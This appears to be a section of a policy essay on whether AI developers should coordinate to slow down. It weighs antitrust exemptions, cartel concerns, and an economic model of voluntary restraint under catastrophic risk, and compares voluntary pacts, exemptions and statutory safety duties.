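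US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed source. The exemption as described would not let developers agree to slow down.

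### Would slowing down protect the leaders?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel," according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar worries. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

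Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because a restriction that Anthropic accepts gives the company an advantage only if the state imposes the same restriction on everyone else. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) is fairer to him. It treats the embedded evaluators as a credible commitment, since Anthropic bears the cost and loses some confidentiality, and expresses suspicion only about the steps that would bind competitors.

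Townhall adds that Amodei, in his essay, asks for audits, which a large company can easily afford, but never mentions product liability, which would cost Anthropic more if its models did more harm. This criticism is reasonable, although liability would not solve the spillover problem. Kinský, in *AI firmy samy žádají bezpečnostní brzdu*, worries that European start-ups could face American developers' safety standards without those developers' money or computing power. He would scale the rules to a model's capability and have independent institutions enforce them.

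Whether slowing down would protect the leaders also depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading developer's models score 100 on a capability scale, a challenger's score 80, and both improve by 20 points a year. The challenger is one year behind. If both must halve their speed, the challenger will need two years to reach the leader's present level. If instead no developer may go above 100 until safety research catches up, the challenger will draw level in one year. A uniform speed limit is therefore more suspect than a ceiling on competition grounds.

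Either limit could also raise profits by letting developers postpone the cost of the next model and sell the current one for longer. The car makers made a similar saving by not competing on exhaust. This possible profit is a reason not to let developers choose the limit themselves, though it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

### Slowing down without an agreement

Companies might also slow down because each finds it profitable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when this can happen. In their model, described earlier, two firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's at rate $\beta$. If they advance together at full speed, both profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$.

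Let $g$ be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and $\lambda$ the yearly rate of disaster once they are ahead of it. In the simplest case, where $\lambda$ doesn't rise as they get further ahead, both firms can keep to the pace of safety research without an agreement if

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Suppose two firms' profits grow by 8% a year when both race, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. If they keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 4% a year, so racing adds 4 percentage points. That extra growth isn't worth it if the risk of disaster is at least 4% a year. A firm also can't gain by speeding up alone, because its rival sees this and speeds up too.

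In a range above that cutoff, the firms might either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that pauses alone while a rival at the same level races loses profit without reducing the risk. In this range, a change in both firms' expectations could move them from racing to a safe pace, and neither would then want to return to racing. At higher levels of risk, racing is no longer stable, because a firm with a large lead would rather stop and wait than keep increasing the danger.

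Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead if it develops a model for months before its rival finds out. Outside evaluators who reported each developer's progress could therefore help, even if the developers had not agreed on a pace. But the German car makers used their knowledge of each other's plans to make sure nobody did better than the minimum. It would be safer for evaluators to give the details to the regulator and publish only a general measure of capability than to share each developer's plans with its rivals.

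Firms that slow down separately for their own reasons have not made an agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply. The law is less clear on public promises, such as Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In other industries, the FTC has treated an invitation to limit competition as unlawful even when no rival accepted it. A lawyer could distinguish a statement about catastrophic risk from one about prices, but that distinction is untested for AI.

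The model probably overstates how easy voluntary restraint is. It has only two firms, and every disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If an accident ruined only the developer that caused it, each rival would have less to fear from the other's recklessness and might even gain customers. But the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Developers that also cared about harm to the public would be more willing to slow down.

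### A pact, an exemption or a statutory duty

The three ways to coordinate carry different risks of collusion.

| Route | Who sets the limits | Whom they bind | How collusion could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pact | Developers | Developers that sign | They choose weak safety terms or slow down for profit |
| Antitrust exemption | Developers, within bounds set by government | Developers that sign | Talks spread to prices, customers or release dates |
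| Statutory duty | Legislature | Every developer the law covers | Developers influence the law, then agree to do no more than it requires |

If a safety pact is voluntary, courts can punish companies that use it as cover for a cartel. But the risk of punishment also discourages honest agreements, and companies outside the pact can keep racing. For joint research and warnings, these drawbacks seem acceptable, because existing law already allows most of that work and the authorities could clarify what is legal with new guidance.

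An exemption would remove some of the deterrent, but the danger is fairly small if the exemption covers only information about threats, as the Banks–Schiff proposal does. An exemption for limits on progress would need much stricter terms, since it would allow the kind of agreement that antitrust law treats most harshly. Congress could require officials to attend the talks and approve each limit, ban any discussion of prices or customers, and end the exemption after two years unless renewed. Even then, the developers would write the first draft of the limits, and companies that hadn't been invited might not learn of them until they took effect.

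A statutory duty has the lowest risk of collusion because developers don't have to negotiate with each other. They can still lobby for it together, and American law generally protects this even when they hope to hurt a competitor. The public can at least read a bill and oppose it before it passes, whereas the Commission learned of the AdBlue agreement only after Daimler confessed.

The diesel case also shows that collusion can continue after a law is in force. Suppose a statute required developers to spend 10% of their research budgets on safety, and three developers with budgets of $1 billion each were already spending 12%. If they agreed to drop to 10%, each could save $20 million without losing customers to a safer rival. All three would still comply with the law, so the statute should state that meeting the minimum is no defence for an agreement not to exceed it.
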